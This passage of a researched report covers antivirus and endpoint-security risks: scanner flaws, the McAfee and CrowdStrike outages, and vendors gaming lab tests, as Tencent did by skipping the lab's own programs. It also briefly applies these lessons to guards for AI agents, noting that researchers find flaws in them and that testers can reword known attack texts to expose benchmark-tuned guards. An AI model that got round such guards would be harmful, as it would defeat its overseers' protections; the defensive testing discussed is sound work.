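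US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, counted 24 affected products and called this "a very serious event" in *Symantec and Norton Security Products Contain Critical Vulnerabilities* (2016). The company's own advisory (Symantec, 2016) covered seven of the eight flaws and was milder. Symantec rated the worst of them 8.6 out of 10 and said a successful attack would typically just crash the program, though it could let an attacker run code. The advisory probably understated the danger, because Ormandy had already built what he described as a completely reliable attack on one of the seven.

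Norton products received the fix automatically, but customers had to manually install new versions of several business products, including Symantec's main product for Windows computers. Symantec knew of no attacks that used the flaws. It added checks to its development process. Less than three months later, it fixed two more flaws in the same engine's handling of RAR archives, according to a second advisory from Symantec (2016).

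### Microsoft's engine, fixed in a weekend

Microsoft had the same kind of problem the next year. According to CERT-EU's *Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability* (2017), Ormandy and his Project Zero colleague Natalie Silvanovich found a flaw in Microsoft's anti-malware engine on 6 May 2017. The flaw, CVE-2017-0290, could give an attacker full control of a computer if the engine scanned a specially made file. With real-time protection on, the engine scanned new files automatically, which would set off the attack.

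Microsoft (2017) rated the flaw critical for a dozen product lines, including Windows Defender, Security Essentials and the Exchange mail server. It released an emergency fix on Monday 8 May and expected most machines to install it within 48 hours, through the same channel that delivered new malware definitions several times a day. Microsoft knew of no attacks when it published its advisory.

Serious flaws have kept appearing. *A critical exploit bypasses Microsoft Defender in Windows 11 and Windows 10* (Okemwa, 2026) reported in June on RoguePlanet, a Defender flaw that can give attackers full control of a machine. *Microsoft Defender Falls Into a Patch-and-Bypass Cycle* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that by September a researcher was saying that a technique called ShieldCrash defeated Microsoft's latest fix. *Researchers find way to weaponize Windows Defender's own driver* (SC Media, 2026)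 describes how someone who already has administrator rights can misuse even a Defender driver with no software flaw.

The Sophos, Symantec and Microsoft cases show that attackers could have broken in through these products, but none of the three vendors knew of an attack. That is somewhat reassuring, but an attacker who takes over a scanner controls the program most likely to notice the break-in, and a spy with a working method would keep it secret.

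### McAfee deletes a piece of Windows

The harm from outages is much better documented. On 21 April 2010, at 6 a.m. Pacific time, the American vendor McAfee released a routine signature update, number 5958. One signature matched svchost.exe, a program Windows uses to run many of its basic services, and McAfee's scanner misidentified it as the virus W32/Wecorl.a.

An alert posted that day by CraigMarcho (2010), a Microsoft employee, explained that the scanner quarantined the file and sent the machine into a cycle of restarts. Other machines lost their network connection. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) identified the affected systems as Windows XP with Service Pack 3.

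Large organisations were hit faster because they managed updates centrally. McAfee's management tool, ePolicy Orchestrator, pushed the bad signature across whole networks but could not undo the damage because the broken machines were offline, according to DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*. Krebs on Security (2010) found that a thread on McAfee's support forum about the failure had over 27,000 views by early that afternoon, US Eastern time. McAfee withdrew the update and issued a corrected one. In a statement reprinted in Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs*, it referred to "moderate to significant performance issues", which understated the problem, since affected computers would not start.

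A lab testing for false positives would have counted this error as one harmless file wrongly flagged, no matter how important the file was or how many customers had it.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon product protects company computers with a program called a sensor, part of which runs in the Windows kernel. CrowdStrike changes the sensor's behaviour in two ways. It releases new versions of the program every so often, and between releases it sends out small files of detection rules, which the sensor reads and applies. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these rule files crashed Windows:

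1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor with a new template for rules about how Windows programs communicate with each other. The template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
2. The tests missed the mismatch because every test rule had a wildcard, meaning "match anything", in the 21st field. The sensor never had to look at the missing value. The first rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers also had a wildcard there, and they worked.
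3. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules in a file called Channel File 291. One of them required a specific match in the 21st field.
4. CrowdStrike's validation program checked the new rules against the template's definition. The definition said 21 fields, so the rules passed.
5. The next time Windows notified the sensor of communication between programs, the sensor tried to read the 21st value in a list of 20. It read memory beyond the end of the list, and because this happened in the kernel, Windows crashed.

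Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices crashed (Winaero, *Microsoft Moves Antivirus and EDR Apps Out of Windows Kernel*). Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. Falcon's driver loads early in the startup process to catch malware that also starts early, so many machines crashed again on restarting, before they could download a corrected file. Technicians had to repair them by hand. About 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

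The root cause analysis lists six failings. CrowdStrike didn't check that the number of fields matched when it built the sensor, and the sensor didn't check the length of the list when it ran. The tests used too narrow a range of rules, the validation program relied on a wrong assumption, and CrowdStrike didn't run every new rule in the real sensor software before release. It also sent the rules out without a staged rollout. Staging could have confined the crashes to the first small group of machines, though it would not have removed the bug.

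Outside certification didn't catch the bug either. Each new version of the Falcon sensor goes through Microsoft's driver tests with the rule files current at the time. CrowdStrike treats the rule files as configuration data rather than code, so it can send out new ones without repeating those tests. But a rule file that makes kernel code read the wrong memory can do as much damage as a bad driver.

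The bug apparently gave attackers no way in. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* argues that the faulty read could crash a machine but could not let anyone run code on it or gain higher privileges.

### Whether the products prevent more harm than they cause

Vendors reply that their products stop far more harm than they cause. CrowdStrike defends both its kernel access and its fast updates on these grounds. Kernel access lets a product block a malicious program before it runs, and rule updates let it respond to new attacks without a new version of the software. Ormandy called antivirus software "a significant tradeoff" because it gives attackers more code to attack. He recommended that Sophos customers switch to a product from Bit9.

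The disagreement is about the size of three quantities:

net benefit = harm from attacks prevented − harm from attacks through the product − harm from outages and false alarms

The benefit of antivirus software depends on what the customer would otherwise use. It is probably large compared with no protection, since scanners stop nearly all common malware. But Windows already includes Defender, and the top scorers in AV-Comparatives' 2026 consumer test stopped only five more samples in every 10,000 than Defender did. That margin alone is a weak reason to replace Defender with another vendor's product. Business products also help companies detect and investigate intruders, which the test doesn't measure.

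Protection scores can't settle the question, because they leave out the harm that products cause. Comparing losses at similar organisations that use different products, including some that rely on Windows' built-in protection, would give better evidence. A simple comparison could mislead, because companies that buy more security may be bigger targets or more careful in other ways. A large company could avoid this by randomly assigning products to its offices and recording break-ins, lost working hours and repair costs. Investigators would also have to record whether an intruder got in through the security product.

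The study would have to run for a long time or cover many vendors. A three-year study of Falcon that ended in June 2024 would have missed the outage that dominates its record. Until someone collects such data, the vendors have the stronger argument about ordinary computers that would otherwise have no protection. Ormandy's argument is stronger for an organisation targeted by a well-funded attacker, because the attacker can afford to look for a flaw in the one product the organisation uses.

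### Staged updates and the move out of the kernel

After the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike began sending new rules to a small test group first, then to successively larger groups. It waits between steps to check for crashes or a surge of false alarms, and can withdraw a rule that causes trouble. Customers can also choose when and where they receive the rules. In 2025, Microsoft made safe deployment and incident response testing conditions of its partner programme for antivirus vendors, according to BornCity's *Microsoft blocks virus scanners from kernel access*. However, staging makes customers in the last group wait longer for protection against a new attack.

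Microsoft is also trying to make errors less damaging by moving security products out of the kernel. It discussed the idea with vendors in September 2024 and gave some of them a private preview in July 2025. Microsoft's *What's next* announced on 17 November 2026 that the resulting Windows endpoint security platform was generally available on Windows 11. A security product can now run as an ordinary program, receive reports of activity involving files, processes and system settings, and tell Windows what to block. If a product or one of its rules causes trouble at startup, Windows has recovery mechanisms.

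The change has affected few customers so far. Bitdefender's free antivirus program and Sophos's business product are due to adopt the platform by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike, ESET, SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI have announced dates in the first half of 2027, and Microsoft plans only a preview version of Defender for the first quarter of that year. Vendors that adopt the platform may still keep their kernel drivers. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu says the platform will "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection.

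The platform also keeps some of the risk in the kernel. In *WESP*, DbgMan (2026) reverse-engineered the platform's software and found a Microsoft kernel driver that evaluates rules supplied by the security products. The driver is written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and one well-tested driver is probably safer than a dozen from different vendors. But if Microsoft's driver mishandles a rule as CrowdStrike's sensor did, the same bug could be present on machines protected by every vendor that has adopted the platform.

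Vendors also have a commercial reason to be wary. Microsoft tried to restrict their access to the kernel in 2006, while it was starting to sell its own antivirus products, according to *Microsoft changes Windows in attempt to prevent next CrowdStrike-style catastrophe*. Microsoft still competes with the companies that will now depend on its platform.

### What makes a security product riskier

These cases support a general rule: the risk that a security product adds grows with its privileges, the complexity of what it parses, the speed of its updates and the number of customers who share it. A rough formula shows how the four fit together:

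expected harm = chance of a serious error × damage per machine × machines affected before someone stops it

Complex parsing makes errors more likely because each format needs more code, all of which an attacker can search for flaws. High privileges increase the damage to each machine, while fast updates and a large customer base increase the number of machines affected. If CrowdStrike had first sent its July 2024 rules to a representative 1% of those 8.5 million machines and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed.

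Fast updates also let vendors fix security flaws sooner. Microsoft could fix most of its customers' machines within two days in 2017 because its engine updated itself, while some Symantec customers stayed exposed until they installed a new version. A vendor can get some of the benefits of both fast and gradual updates by releasing urgent security fixes quickly and ordinary detection rules in stages, provided it tests the urgent fixes well.

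All these products became case studies because something went wrong, so they can't show how often a product with high privileges or fast updates causes serious harm. Researchers have already begun to find flaws in agent guards, and the rule can still rank guard designs by how much risk they add. A guard that unpacks every attachment, holds the agent's passwords and takes instant updates from a vendor with thousands of customers adds more risk than a fixed rule that only checks an email's recipient.

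## 2002–2025: disputes over who may test, who pays and who cheats

Buyers rely mainly on outside tests to learn how well a security product works and how many false alarms it raises. Vendors have a lot of money at stake in these tests, and since 2002 they have fought with testers and each other over who may publish results, which version of a product a lab should test and who chooses the attacks.

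### A licence that forbade reviews

In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion compared six firewalls, including Gauntlet from Network Associates, which also sold McAfee antivirus software. The magazine had apparently asked permission to review Gauntlet, been refused and gone ahead anyway. Gauntlet did badly, and Network Associates protested, quoting a notice on its disks and download page that told customers not to publish reviews or benchmark results without the company's consent.

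Eliot Spitzer, the attorney general of New York, sued Network Associates, the maker of McAfee software, in 2002. Pinsent Masons' *New York sues for right to criticise McAfee software* quotes him calling it "unconscionable" to censor debate about a product. Network Associates replied that it had never enforced the notice, that other software companies had similar terms, and that nobody had shown a customer was misled. In July 2001 it had also started replacing the notice with a request that reviewers check with the company that they had the current version. That request was reasonable, since a review of an outdated product also misleads buyers. But Spitzer's office produced a licence printed in September 2001 that still restricted the publication of benchmark results.

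Justice Marilyn Shafer ruled for the state in January 2003. Her decision, in FindLaw's *People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc*, rests on the wording of the notice, which presented the ban as one of several "rules and regulations". The licence agreement in the box contained no such ban and was, by its own terms, the whole agreement. A customer who read both could reasonably conclude that the ban came from the law or from some outside body. Shafer held that this could deceive people, and that the state didn't have to prove it had deceived anyone. She barred the company from selling software with the notice and ordered it to give the attorney general 30 days' warning before restricting reviews again. Spitzer wanted a penalty of 50 cents per copy, but Shafer put off deciding on it until the company had counted the copies.

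Shafer objected to misleading wording and did not hold that every ban on reviews was illegal, so the ruling was a narrower victory for free-speech advocates and product reviewers than Bowman (2003) suggested in *Court*. Fourteen years later, CrowdStrike's standard terms still prohibited "any competitive analysis" of its products. Congress went further than Shafer with the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids standard-form contract terms that stop a customer from assessing a product's performance.

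### Kaspersky's harmless files

In 2010, Kaspersky complained about its rivals and about how labs ran their tests. Its staff made 20 harmless files, set the company's own scanner to flag ten of them as malicious, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal, a website that runs each file through many vendors' scanners and shares the results with those vendors. Within ten days, up to 14 other vendors were flagging those ten files.

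Kaspersky blamed the copying on tests in which a lab scans a large collection of files without running them. A vendor can do well in such a test by flagging whatever its competitors flag. If the lab decides whether a file is malware by how many scanners flag it, copied mistakes can even count as correct. Vendors can defend copying on the grounds that they receive far more files than their analysts can examine, and that a respected rival's verdict is real evidence about a file. Because Kaspersky planted the errors itself, the experiment shows that vendors copied verdicts but not how often this caused false alarms in ordinary use.

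In 2015 two former employees, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that Kaspersky had for years tried to trick rivals into flagging important harmless files. Kaspersky denied it. No court or lab ever ruled on the copying, and the only remedy is for labs to confirm by their own analysis that each sample is malicious. The "Thinkgrinder" false alarms of 2026 suggest that the copying continues.

### Two ways to cheat: Qihoo and Tencent

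In spring 2015, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin jointly accused the Chinese vendor Qihoo 360 of submitting for testing a different product from the one its customers ran. Qihoo's program could use four detection engines. Graham Cluley's *Revealed* quotes the labs' finding that every version submitted for testing had an engine licensed from Bitdefender switched on and Qihoo's own QVM engine switched off. As far as the labs could tell, users in Qihoo's main markets had the Bitdefender engine off and QVM on by default, which they said gave users considerably weaker protection and probably more false alarms.

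Qihoo also admitted to other changes for the tests, such as sending cloud lookups to servers closer to the labs, but it denied manipulation. According to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*, Qihoo argued that it had clearly declared the configuration, and that it gave the public its own engine because most of its users' devices had little computing power. It also said that the labs' methods reflected the habits of Western internet users.

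Qihoo may have been right that Chinese users face different threats, but that would be a reason to test the Chinese version. According to The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015), the labs replied that users could change the engines but most never touch the settings, so a test should use the defaults. The labs withdrew Qihoo's certifications for the year, and Qihoo left their tests.

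Qihoo had meanwhile accused two Chinese competitors, Baidu and Tencent, of doing the same. Computerworld's *Antivirus test labs call Chinese security company cheat* reports that the labs found markers with the names of test labs in both companies' products, but no evidence that these gave a significant advantage. AV-TEST then looked at its speed tests, which measure how much a product slows the computer down, and found a more serious problem.

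Tencent's speed had improved sharply from one month to the next. In iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*, AV-TEST's Andreas Marx explains that Tencent's scanner was skipping the programs the lab used for its measurements. It recognised them by file name, such as "AcroRd32.exe" for Adobe's PDF reader, and the list of names changed each month to match the lab's next set of programs. When AV-TEST renamed its tools, Tencent's product slowed down significantly.

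John Hawes of Virus Bulletin told The Register he thought Tencent had used the data its software sent back from each machine to learn which programs the labs used (*Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests*, 2015). The trick also put customers at risk, because an attacker could give malware the name of one of those programs and the scanner might ignore it.

The labs revoked Tencent's awards for 2015 and promised stricter controls. The Qihoo and Tencent cases call for different controls. A lab could catch Qihoo by downloading its product the way an ordinary customer in its home market would. That would not have caught Tencent, because the skipping was in all its recent public versions. To catch Tencent, the lab had to change the test in a way that should not affect a product not designed to cheat. Testers of agent guards could likewise reword familiar attack texts and check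 whether the scores fall.

### Cylance and the choice of samples

The American company Cylance sold an antivirus program that used machine learning to judge files it had never seen, and argued that the usual tests favoured older vendors by relying on known malware. Competitors accused Cylance of avoiding fair tests. According to SecurityWeek, Sophos wrote in June 2016 that whenever Cylance's product came under real scrutiny, Cylance put "the fear of lawsuits into the minds of its partners". Sophos was a rival, but Cylance's licence terms did restrict independent testing.

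Cylance encouraged potential customers to run their own comparisons instead. In late 2016 an engineer at a large company ran one with 48 files that Cylance had supplied as malware. Cylance's product flagged all 48, and competing products missed some. The engineer told Ars Technica in 2017 that he had then examined the files and found that seven were not malware, so the products that had not flagged those seven were correct.

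Cylance's general defence was that it altered known malware to imitate new attacks, which is close to what Consumer Reports had done in 2006. The idea is sound, but altering a malicious program can break it, so someone has to check that each altered file still does harm, and a vendor whose product is in the comparison is a poor choice. One engineer's account isn't enough to establish how common the problem was, but a customer who takes samples from one vendor is letting that vendor design the test.

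The quarrel faded when NSS Labs, an outside tester, gave Cylance a score of 99.69% in its first test of "advanced endpoint protection" in February 2017. Cylance came third, according to the Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*, and issued a press release about the result.

### CrowdStrike tries to stop a report

CrowdStrike came twelfth of 13 in the same test, with a score of 74.17% and a "caution" rating. It had tried to stop NSS Labs from publishing the results.

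In April 2016 CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs to test its Falcon product privately. CrowdStrike was unhappy with the results, partly because the tests treated legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. NSS Labs ran a second round of tests. While the two companies were discussing a third, NSS Labs told CrowdStrike that it also planned a public test. CrowdStrike refused to take part, so NSS Labs got Falcon through another company. On 10 February 2017, four days before the RSA security conference where NSS Labs was due to present the results, CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to block their release.

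The US District Court for the District of Delaware's *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc* (2017) deals with three claims:

1. CrowdStrike said NSS Labs had broken their contract by using confidential information from the private test. The judge was not convinced that it had. NSS Labs might have failed to return or destroy its copy of Falcon, but CrowdStrike could recover money for that later.
2. CrowdStrike said NSS Labs had induced the other company to break CrowdStrike's terms by handing over Falcon. The judge found no sign that NSS Labs knew of that contract, and any breach had already happened, so there was nothing left to prevent.
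3. CrowdStrike said NSS Labs had misappropriated trade secrets. The judge called this claim "tenuous at best". NSS Labs had done black-box testing, in which the tester attacks a product and records what it stops without looking at how it works, and the report revealed no secrets.

The judge also thought publication served the public, and cited the 2016 act on consumer reviews as a sign of the public's interest in such assessments. If the results were wrong, CrowdStrike could publish a rebuttal. A testing company's business would be at risk if any vendor that disliked its methods could have a report blocked.

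CrowdStrike disconnected Falcon from its cloud service before the test was over, and NSS Labs acknowledged from the start that the final rating might otherwise have been different. In May 2019 the two companies reached a confidential settlement. According to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019), NSS Labs retracted the Falcon results as inaccurate, apologised, and admitted that it had not properly configured the product "with prevention capabilities enabled".

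NSS Labs made that statement as part of a settlement whose other terms are secret, so it may have conceded more than it believed. But the admission is specific, and a product with its blocking switched off would score badly. The judge had only a few days and little evidence when describing the results as "likely true".

His ruling is a strong precedent for testers, although it decided only a request for an emergency order. It also relied on CrowdStrike being able to correct the record. NSS Labs had argued that an injunction would ruin its report because products change so fast that nobody cares about old results. Corrections lose their value for the same reason, and this one came 27 months late.

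### What AMTSO's standard certifies

By then AMTSO had adopted a procedure meant to catch such errors before publication. Its Testing Protocol Standard, from May 2018, sets out what testers and vendors owe each other. The 2025 compliance report on a test by the lab MRG Effitas, from AMTSO (2025), lists the requirements of version 1.3, and they fit the order of a test:

1. **Notice.** The lab notifies the vendors before the test starts, directly or through a public posting, and includes its test plan.
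2. **Plan.** The plan gives the purpose, dates, method and scoring. It also explains how the lab will find its malware samples, how it will confirm that they are malicious, and how it will handle disputes.
3. **Participation.** Any vendor whose product is in the test may become a "Participant". Participants can check how the lab has configured their product and comment on the test, and in return they make certain declarations. The lab may charge for involvement in a test, but it can't charge extra for this status.
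4. **Testing.** The lab keeps its logs until all disputes are over. If a Participant's product seems to be malfunctioning, the lab contacts the vendor before the test ends.
5. **Report.** The lab names the product versions, links to the plan and to vendors' comments, and discloses who funded the test and any conflicts of interest.
6. **Compliance.** An AMTSO assessor compares what the lab did with these requirements and publishes the outcome.

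Steps 3 and 4 address what went wrong in the Falcon test. If NSS Labs had followed them and CrowdStrike had cooperated, somebody would probably have noticed that the blocking features were off. But CrowdStrike didn't want to be in the test, and the standard can't make a vendor cooperate.

The standard doesn't prescribe a testing method. A lab could use ten old viruses that every product recognises, disclose this in its plan and still comply. "Confirmed Compliant" means that the lab followed the procedure, not that it measured the right thing or that the results are correct.

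The report on MRG Effitas also shows that a compliant test can omit a vendor's results. Trend Micro objected to the choice of product tested and asked to be left out of the final report. The lab, whose policy let vendors opt out, removed Trend Micro after the dispute period ended. The standard requires a lab that offers an opt-out to honour it, so AMTSO confirmed that the test, with its seven remaining vendors, was compliant. Trend Micro may have had a good reason to leave, but if vendors can withdraw after seeing their results, the published scores will tend to overstate how well products perform overall.

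Few vendors ask for the full set of rights. In AMTSO's *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026), two vendors chose to become Participants and 20 were merely "Included". The entry also says the test started on 9 April and notification was given on 15 April, although the standard requires advance notice. One date may be a clerical error, and AMTSO confirmed the test as compliant. Readers who rely on the compliance label should still check the details.

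### NSS Labs sues AMTSO

NSS Labs was a member of AMTSO but refused to follow the standard. On 18 September 2018 it sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET under US antitrust law. It alleged that vendors had met in San Francisco in February 2017 and agreed to have AMTSO adopt a standard, and then to refuse to deal with any tester that didn't follow it. It also accused them of using licence terms to keep their products out of comparative tests. In May 2018 a Symantec employee had emailed AMTSO's members that Symantec would commission private tests only from labs that followed the standard. According to NSS Labs, other vendors made the same announcement two days later.

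NSS Labs mainly objected that the standard's advance notice lets vendors tailor their products to the test, SearchSecurity reports. AMTSO denied all the claims. In a statement quoted in CyberScoop's *NSS Labs files antitrust suit against multiple cybersecurity vendors*, it urged NSS Labs to bring its concerns "back to the table". CrowdStrike called NSS Labs a "pay-to-play" business that obtained products by fraud.

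The objection is partly right. A vendor that knows the dates and the type of attack can assign extra staff or tighten its settings for those weeks. But a plan for collecting malware doesn't reveal which files the lab will use. Tencent had also found ways to tune its product to the labs' tools three years before the standard existed. Secrecy has drawbacks too, as NSS Labs' own mistake with Falcon shows.

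Most of the legal argument was about which of two rules the court should apply to the vendors' conduct. US courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", whatever their effect. Courts judge other agreements by the "rule of reason", under which the plaintiff must define a market and show that the agreement harmed competition in it. A 2004 law exempts genuine standards bodies from per se treatment, and AMTSO said it was one.

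The Justice Department disagreed that a court could assume this. It had reportedly opened a civil investigation of the vendors and AMTSO in February 2019, according to MLex's *Cybersecurity testing standards under antitrust scrutiny at Justice Department* (2019). In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), filed that June, the department pointed out that the exemption requires a "balance of interests". AMTSO conceded that its vendor members outnumbered its testers, by about three to one according to The National Law Review. The department explained that even if a body requires, say, 70% of votes to pass a standard, a group with a large enough majority can pass one without any agreement from the others. The department addressed only the exemption and did not argue that the vendors had broken the law.

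Judge Beth Labson Freeman of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint in August 2019 but allowed NSS Labs to amend it. Her *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* finds gaps in almost every part of the complaint. ESET had voted against the standard, and NSS Labs did not allege that it had attended the San Francisco meeting. AMTSO had only held what looked like a legitimate vote on a voluntary standard, which NSS Labs was free to ignore and did. The standard's stated purpose, making tests fairer through communication, was plausible enough to rule out treating the standard as illegal per se. Under the rule of reason, NSS Labs had not properly defined the relevant markets or shown what share of them the vendors controlled.

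Freeman didn't decide whether AMTSO qualified for the exemption or whether vendors had organised a boycott. NSS Labs dropped the case on 3 December 2019, saying that AMTSO had become "more fair and balanced in its structure" (NSS Labs, 2019). That may be true, or the company may have needed a dignified way to end an expensive lawsuit. No court has decided whether competing vendors may jointly refuse to work with testers that reject their standard.

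### The end of NSS Labs

NSS Labs closed on 15 October 2020 and blamed the pandemic. Its founder, Bob Walder, doubted this because staff could test products remotely. SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil* (2020) quotes a former employee who said the company had been "running out of cash" before the private equity firm Consecutive bought it in October 2019. Some former staff thought the antitrust case was unwinnable and had probably cost a great deal.

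The lawsuits were not the only drain. NSS Labs had taken venture capital to build a service that continuously checked companies' defences, and few companies bought it. Vikram Phatak, its chief executive until 2018, called the decision a mistake in Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Abrupt Shutdown Leaves Many Unanswered Questions* (2020). He attributed the closure itself to "internal strife" at Consecutive. A former employee also said that some vendors had come to see the testing as unreliable and opaque, which hurt because most of the company's revenue came from vendors. It is impossible to say how much each problem contributed, but a lab in that position could hardly afford long fights with the companies that paid it. (A relaunched NSS Labs is now testing again.)

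### Three vendors leave MITRE's evaluations

In 2020 many people in the industry hoped MITRE would provide a calmer alternative. MITRE is an American non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques real attackers use. Since 2019 it has run evaluations in which it imitates a known group of attackers, step by step, and records what each product detects. Vendors volunteer, and anyone can read the results for free.

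In June 2025 Microsoft announced that it would skip that year's MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, says the decision would let the company concentrate on its Secure Future Initiative, an internal security programme, and on new products. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew in September, citing similar engineering priorities. All three praised MITRE or outside testing as they left.

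In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, agreed that taking part used a lot of vendors' resources but gave further reasons for the withdrawals. He said his team tries to make the test harder every year and may have gone too far. It had also stopped holding an annual forum where vendors helped set the test's goals. Vishal Santharam of the software company ManageEngine pointed to two changes in the test. In 2024 MITRE began counting each product's alerts, and in 2025 it added attacks on cloud systems.

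Others thought the exercise had become mostly marketing. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike called it "vendor theater", though his company took part in 2025. Microsoft had used its results to promote Defender as recently as December 2024. Palo Alto Networks noted in its withdrawal statement that it had detected 100% of the attack techniques in the past two rounds. A vendor with that record can't improve on it and has a lot to lose from a harder test, though this doesn't prove that the company left for that reason.

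The three vendors' withdrawal was part of a longer decline in participation. Techzine counts 30 participants in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. The difficulty of the 2025 round can't explain the drop of ten in 2024. MITRE started counting alerts that year, which fits Santharam's explanation. But vendors had individual reasons too. CrowdStrike, for example, may have skipped the 2024 round because of its July outage.

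MITRE planned to bring back the vendor forum for 2026, which might attract some of the vendors that had left. It could also make the test easier than buyers would like, because a voluntary test has to stay acceptable to vendors. A buyer who looks only at the results will not see the products that vendors chose not to enter.

### Who pays the labs

Somebody has to pay for testing, and it has usually been the vendors. Labs have raised money in four main ways, each with a different drawback:

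| Source of money | Example | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendors pay for tests | NSS Labs' private tests, under non-disclosure agreements | Vendors can keep bad results secret |
| Vendors pay for logos, reprints and feedback | AV-Comparatives | The lab may earn more when more products do well |
| Buyers pay for reports | NSS Labs' 2017 report, at $2,500 in full or $750 for one product | Buyers can often learn the main results without paying |
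| Public bodies pay | European Union and Tyrol regional funding for AV-Comparatives | The money depends on budgets and political priorities |

Most labs combine several sources of income. AV-Comparatives receives money from joint projects with the University of Innsbruck and tests products on commission for magazines and companies. Vendors can enter its public tests for free, but since 2008 it has charged them for services such as bug reports, lists of missed samples and the use of its material in advertising. AV-Comparatives' *Fee structure* states that the fees have "no influence at all on the results".

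The services give a lab opposite incentives. A vendor that wins an award has a reason to license the logo, so the lab gains by giving out many awards. But the lab can also earn money from a hard test, because vendors that do poorly have a reason to buy the list of samples they missed. Nothing in these disputes proves that a lab sold a good score, and the three labs were willing to take awards away from large vendors, as they did with Qihoo and Tencent.

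NSS Labs paid for its group tests itself, but it also sold private tests to the same vendors. CrowdStrike accused it of pay-to-play. Years earlier, after NSS Labs found Internet Explorer safer than Chrome, Google complained that Microsoft had paid for the tests, according to Business Insider's *$667 million startup Crowdstrike just lost an ugly public spat*.

After the closure, Phatak still thought a lab could succeed by serving the companies that buy security products, but probably not with venture capital, because investors want faster growth than testing can provide. Such a lab would depend less on vendors' goodwill, but it would need enough buyers to pay for results that its competitors publish for free.

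AMTSO's standard helps by requiring labs to disclose how they funded a test, but a general statement about funding doesn't let readers check for bias. If labs also published which vendors bought which services, readers could see whether a product scores better at labs its maker pays than at other labs.

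## 1990–2025: how antivirus vendors earned money and which rules reached them

Buyers depend on outside tests because they can rarely judge an antivirus program themselves. One economic theory predicts that good products will struggle in such markets.

### A market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars, where a bad car is a "lemon", to describe what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. If a town has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each, buyers who can't tell them apart will offer about $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons are left, and the price falls to $1,000. In 2001 Ross Anderson used the theory in *Why Information Security is Hard* to explain why bad security products drive out good ones.

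Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, extend the argument to antivirus software. Users who can't tell good from bad might as well buy a $10 product as a better one for $20, so vendors compete on price and quality suffers. The following made-up figures show how this could happen:

| Per customer, per year | Better product | Worse product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worth to the buyer | $40 | $10 |
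| Cost to the vendor, including research | $28 | $4 |

1. If buyers could see quality, the better product would sell for somewhere between $28 and $40, and both sides would gain.
2. Buyers can't see quality, and they think any product is equally likely to be good or bad. They will pay at most the average, $25.
3. At $25 the better vendor loses $3 on every customer. It can leave the market or cut its research until its product is no better than the other.
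4. Buyers realise that only poor products remain, and the most they will pay falls to $10.

The better product survives only if buyers believe that at least 60% of products are good, because at 60% the average product is worth $28. A software vendor is more likely to cut research than to leave the market, since an extra copy costs almost nothing to make. It can keep selling at $25 but can't pay for the work that made its product better.

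A test can prevent this. Suppose half of all products are good and a lab judges each one correctly 80% of the time. Then 80% of the products it recommends will be good, and a recommended product will be worth $34 on average, enough to pay for the better one. But a lab that recommends nearly everything barely helps. If all the good products pass and so do 95% of the bad ones, a product that passes is worth about $25.40 on average, compared with $25 without the test.

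Real antivirus tests now look more like the second case, since all 20 products in AV-Comparatives' 2026 consumer test stopped more than 99% of the samples. The test may be too easy, but it's also likely that few products still handle common malware badly. Vendors value test results, and even Microsoft advertised a certificate from an outside lab, West Coast Labs, when it launched a free antivirus program in 2009.

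Anderson was sceptical of evaluations in general because of who paid for them. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, the vendor chooses and pays the evaluator, which gives the vendor a reason to look for the most lenient one. He had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of them. He preferred an older American scheme, the Orange Book, in which the government evaluated products it would rely on itself.

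The lemons theory also assumes that sellers know how good their products are. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argues instead that sellers are as ignorant as buyers and that security is a market for "silver bullets". It cites a Forrester survey in which nearly all companies rated their security controls as equally effective, regardless of how many incidents they had suffered. The survey covered buyers, so it doesn't show what vendors knew, and the post concedes that it can't settle the argument. Anderson and Moore also accept that software vendors sometimes don't know how secure their products are.

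Both theories fit parts of the antivirus market. A vendor with millions of customers knows much more than any of them about how its product handles common malware, but it may know no more than they do about attacks that nobody noticed. The difference matters for regulation, because a law against lying can't stop a vendor from selling a poor product that it believes works.

### Trials and renewals

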